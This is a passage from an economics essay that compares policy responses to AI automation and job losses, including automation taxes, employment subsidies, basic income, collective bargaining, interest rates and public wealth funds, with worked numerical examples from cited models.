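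### Payments that don't change the decision

A general profit tax takes the same fraction of a firm's profit whatever the firm does, so it doesn't change which choice is most profitable. In the example, a firm earns an extra 0.050 by automating 66.5 percent of its tasks rather than 35 percent. A 30 percent profit tax reduces that gain to 0.035, so the firm still earns more by automating the larger share.

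A basic income adds the same amount to spending no matter how many workers the firms lay off. It raises sales and protects people from poverty, but it doesn't change the firms' incentive to automate the next task.

Giving workers shares in their firms helps slightly, because some of the profit comes back as sales. But even if workers received all the profits, the ten firms would still automate 63.6 percent of tasks. No firm would voluntarily share its profits to increase its sales, because it would get back only 5 cents for each dollar it shared.

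Agreements between firms have a similar problem. If five of the ten firms agreed to maximize their combined profit, they would automate 52.5 percent of tasks while the other five stayed at 66.5 percent. Each member would gain by automating more than agreed, and the other members couldn't easily check how much it had automated.

Payments that go only to displaced workers are different because they reduce ℓ. But payments funded by general taxes make layoffs less harmful without preventing them. Suppose the payments let displaced workers recover 80 percent of their wages. The automation rate that maximizes joint profit rises from 35 to 60 percent, and the firms automate 69 percent, slightly more than they would without the payments. Workers' income is then 86 percent of its level before automation, although more of them have lost their jobs than would have without the payments.

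Full compensation would eliminate the gap between the two rates, at 70 percent automation. It would also cost the government 0.49 per task-position, twice what the firms would gain from AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas add that generous payments may discourage people from retraining or looking for work.

### How long is temporary?

In Banerjee and Wang's city, a temporary subsidy can move the economy from the automated state to the high-employment one. With their central numbers, a subsidy slightly above 1.8 percent of a full team's payroll makes it worthwhile for a firm to rebuild its team even if no other firm does. The city could pay the subsidy directly or buy services that people have checked. It could also tax unattended AI, which would cost the public nothing once every firm had rebuilt its team.

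If firms look only at current profits, the subsidy can end once 51.9 percent of them have full teams. If they look ahead, the city has to keep paying until about 99 percent of firms have full teams, because below that level pessimism alone could still set off a wave of automation.

This greatly affects the cost. Suppose firms get a chance to reorganize every two years on average, and each rebuilds its team at the first opportunity. In the first case, the subsidy lasts about a year and a half and costs less than 1 percent of one year's payroll in total. In the second, it lasts more than nine years and costs about 13 percent.

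Severance rules could shorten how long the subsidy is needed. If switching to automation costs a firm 10 percent of its annual payroll, the subsidy can end after two and a half years, when about 71 percent of firms have full teams. However, if rebuilding a team is also expensive, firms will need a larger subsidy to start rebuilding.

These figures assume that AI's capabilities stay the same. If AI could displace 42 percent of a team instead of 37.5 percent, firms would keep their staff only with a permanent subsidy of at least 2.9 percent of payroll. Banerjee and Wang would support this subsidy only if the local economy were still better off with full teams.

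A temporary subsidy can fail even before then because automation is narrowly risk dominant in the central case. If random shocks and very quick reorganization lead firms to the risk-dominant choice, a permanent subsidy of just over 0.07 percent of payroll does more good than a larger temporary one.

### Subsidize the job or strengthen the union?

Wang and Wong propose a subsidy for jobs that AI could take over, equal to the value of what AI learns from one more worker. In their model, the subsidy raises welfare by 26.6 percent at first and 52.1 percent after two decades, mainly because firms create more jobs and workers become more productive. These estimates rely on the same doubtful learning and error rates as the 23 percent employment loss.

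In their model, it doesn't matter whether the firm or the worker receives the subsidy, because the two sides bargain over the total. In the earlier Nash example, the job produced 100, the worker's outside option was 20, the firm's was 30, and the wage was 45. A subsidy can raise that wage by as much as a stronger union can, but someone else pays for it:

| | Wage | Firm's profit | What AI must earn before the firm replaces the worker |
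|---|---|---|---|
| No policy | 45 | 55 | More than 80 |
| Subsidy of 20 for the job | 55 | 65 | More than 100 |
| Union raises the worker's share of the surplus from 50 to 70 percent | 55 | 45 | More than 80 |

The subsidy makes the job safer, but taxpayers fund the raise, half the money goes to the firm, and the wage falls back to 45 if the government stops paying. The union's gain comes out of profits and lasts as long as workers can bargain together.

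In Wang and Wong's model, a larger share for workers can also lead firms to advertise fewer jobs, because advertising costs money and the firms expect to keep less of the surplus. With the paper's numbers, an equal split of the surplus between workers and firms is best. That calculation leaves out any value people place on having a say at work.

American unions and their allies are asking for stronger bargaining rights. In a November 30, 2026 brief for the Economic Policy Institute, *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI*, Margaret Poydock and Samantha Sanders called on policymakers to pass bills like the PRO Act, which would, among other things, fine employers that illegally retaliate against union organizers. The House passed versions of the act in 2020 and 2021, but the Senate did not, and it had not become law when the brief appeared.

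Poydock and Sanders point out that unions have already won limits on surveillance and protections against job displacement. The brief is part of a series the institute produces with partners including the tech institute of the AFL-CIO, a union federation, so its support for unions is to be expected. Even so, contracts that cover the use of AI help address a problem with raising pay alone, which is that it encourages automation.

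Another brief in the series proposes stronger unemployment insurance. This would cover some of the income people lose in a layoff and improve their outside option in pay negotiations, though firms would then have more reason to replace them.

### Taxing one use of AI and subsidizing another

In Afrouzi and colleagues' model, firms automate too much junior work and create too few new tasks, because they don't count what workers would learn from either. The paper proposes a tax on the profits from automated tasks and a subsidy for spending on new ones. Both have the same rate,

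T = 1 − (1 − g)^(e − 1),

where g is the uncounted value of learning, as a fraction of the wage, and e measures how easily customers switch between products. If g is 10 percent and e is 3, the tax and the subsidy are both 19 percent. A firm will then automate a task only if AI does it at least 10 percent more cheaply than a worker.

Unlike the general profit tax in the layoff trap, this tax changes firms' decisions, because a firm can avoid it by giving the task back to a junior.

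A blanket tax on AI could backfire. It would discourage firms from replacing juniors, but it would also make it more expensive for managers to use AI to create work for juniors to learn from. Even in the simplified version of the model, where managers don't use AI directly, the effect depends on where the economy starts. In the earlier example with two steady states, a tax that increases the scaled price of AI by 2 percent raises skill growth from 0.6 to 0.9 percent a year in the low-learning state, but lowers it from 1.7 to 1.5 percent in the high-learning state.

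The paired tax and subsidy may not move an economy out of the low-learning state if it is already there. Afrouzi and colleagues prove that the best outcome is an equilibrium under these policies, but not that it is the only one. They also consider a simpler wage subsidy, which would discourage automation and encourage new tasks but would also lead firms to produce too much of whatever workers make.

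### Interest rates and spending

Whether AI layoffs reduce total demand depends partly on the central bank. Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, model an economy where workers spend everything they earn and owners save more as they get richer. In their example, automation raises capital's share of income from 40 to 43 percent and increases potential output by 10 percent. If the central bank keeps the real interest rate fixed, output eventually falls by about 7 percent because people spend too little. If it adjusts the rate to maintain full employment, the same technology leads to a boom.

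The central bank faces two obstacles. At first, firms need less labor, so they will employ everyone only if real wages fall. Employers rarely cut pay, so prices have to rise instead, and the economy can have inflation even while productivity improves. Later, workers may spend so little that full employment would require an interest rate below zero, which the central bank can't set.

An employment subsidy helps by lowering firms' costs and giving workers more to spend. Fornaro and Wolf assume the subsidy is funded by a tax on owners and is too small to change which tasks firms automate, so in their model it supports demand without reducing automation.

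Central banks also can't limit an interest rate cut to the sector AI affects. *Monetary Policy in an AI-Driven Two-Speed Economy* (Brault, Haghighi and Yang, 2026) studies an economy where AI affects one of two sectors. To restore full employment, the central bank has to cut its rate by 3.34 percentage points if AI automates tasks, but by only 1.48 points if AI augments workers with the same effect on output. Either cut raises prices in the other sector, where people already have jobs. Brault and colleagues also warn that low rates could delay workers' necessary move out of the affected sector.

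Subsidies for employing people are a possible remedy under several of these diagnoses, so they are a safer choice when the diagnosis is uncertain. In the layoff trap, paying firms 0.315 for each task a person does would cut automation to 35 percent, just as the tax does. But the subsidy would cost the government 0.20 per task-position, whereas the tax raises 0.11. The tax could hold down wages, however, if Caballero's model is the right one.

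### A public share of the profits

A public wealth fund would own part of the economy on behalf of all citizens and could pay them dividends. In the layoff trap, it would work much like worker ownership and barely reduce automation.

A fund that owned computing power would matter much more if wages collapsed. In the Restrepo example with 9,900 units of computing power, each of 100 workers earns 1. A fund that owned a quarter of the computing power could pay each worker about 25. To maintain its share of the economy, the fund would have to keep investing in new companies.

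Citizens would still depend on whoever controlled the payments. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an oil fund since 1982. In 2016, the governor cut the payment by about half, and the state's supreme court later upheld the cut. Alaskans could at least vote against the politicians responsible. A fund would give people more leverage if they could also decide how it voted its shares, but most of that leverage would depend on a working democracy.

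### What could a tax office count?

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think tax officials could estimate automation from payroll and purchasing records, since officials can demand information that rival firms can't. That may work when a firm replaces ten clerks with AI. Automation is harder to estimate when a firm expands without hiring, as many companies in Anthropic's interviews planned to do, or when a new company has no earlier payroll to compare.

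A tax on layoffs would miss both cases and might make firms more reluctant to hire. A tax on AI spending would be easier to collect, but it would apply in the same way to firms that use AI to help their staff and firms that use it to replace them. Employment subsidies have a practical advantage because the government mainly needs to know whom a firm employs.

Firms could also move automated work abroad. If moving a task costs less than the 0.315 tax, a firm gains by moving it, and the country loses the tax revenue without saving the job. Foreign competitors would also gain an advantage, unless the tax applied to services they sold in the country. This problem is serious for call centers but much less so for restaurants. Taxing AI would be especially hard for a single city, whereas a subsidy for keeping staff would give firms a reason to stay.

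Governments may hesitate for all these reasons. The European Parliament, for example, rejected a tax on robots in 2017. Equitable Growth's *Five policy planks to prepare U.S. workers for dislocation* argues that uncertainty about the speed and scale of job losses is no excuse for failing to help workers now. That argument is more persuasive for unemployment insurance, which pays out only when people lose their jobs, than for an automation tax that could be three times too high.

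Governments that depend on taxes from wages have a reason to protect jobs, but an automation tax could weaken that reason. The more the tax raised, the less revenue the government would lose when firms replaced people.

### Income without leverage

Most of these policies do more for workers' income than for their leverage:

| Policy | Income | Leverage |
|---|---|---|
| Automation tax | Preserves some wages | Firms still need more people's work |
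| Payments to displaced workers | Replace some lost wages | Better outside option for people who still have jobs |
| Basic income | Raises everyone's income | Workers can hold out longer in a strike |
| Employment subsidy | Raises pay and saves jobs | Replacing workers is less attractive while the government pays |
| Lower interest rates | Support jobs and sales | More job offers, if inflation allows |
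| Collective bargaining | Raises pay, up to the limit set by AI | Workers can withhold their labor together and negotiate over AI |
| Public wealth fund | Pays dividends | Depends on who controls the shares and payments |

A basic income can replace lost wages without restoring workers' bargaining power. It could pay a striking worker's rent for months, but if AI can do the job almost as cheaply, the employer can wait even longer. To have any influence over that employer, the worker would need a vote on the company's board or a government that still listened to voters.

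Collective bargaining also works best while firms still need people. A union could use the leverage it has now to win rights that don't depend on future strikes, such as voting shares or board seats.
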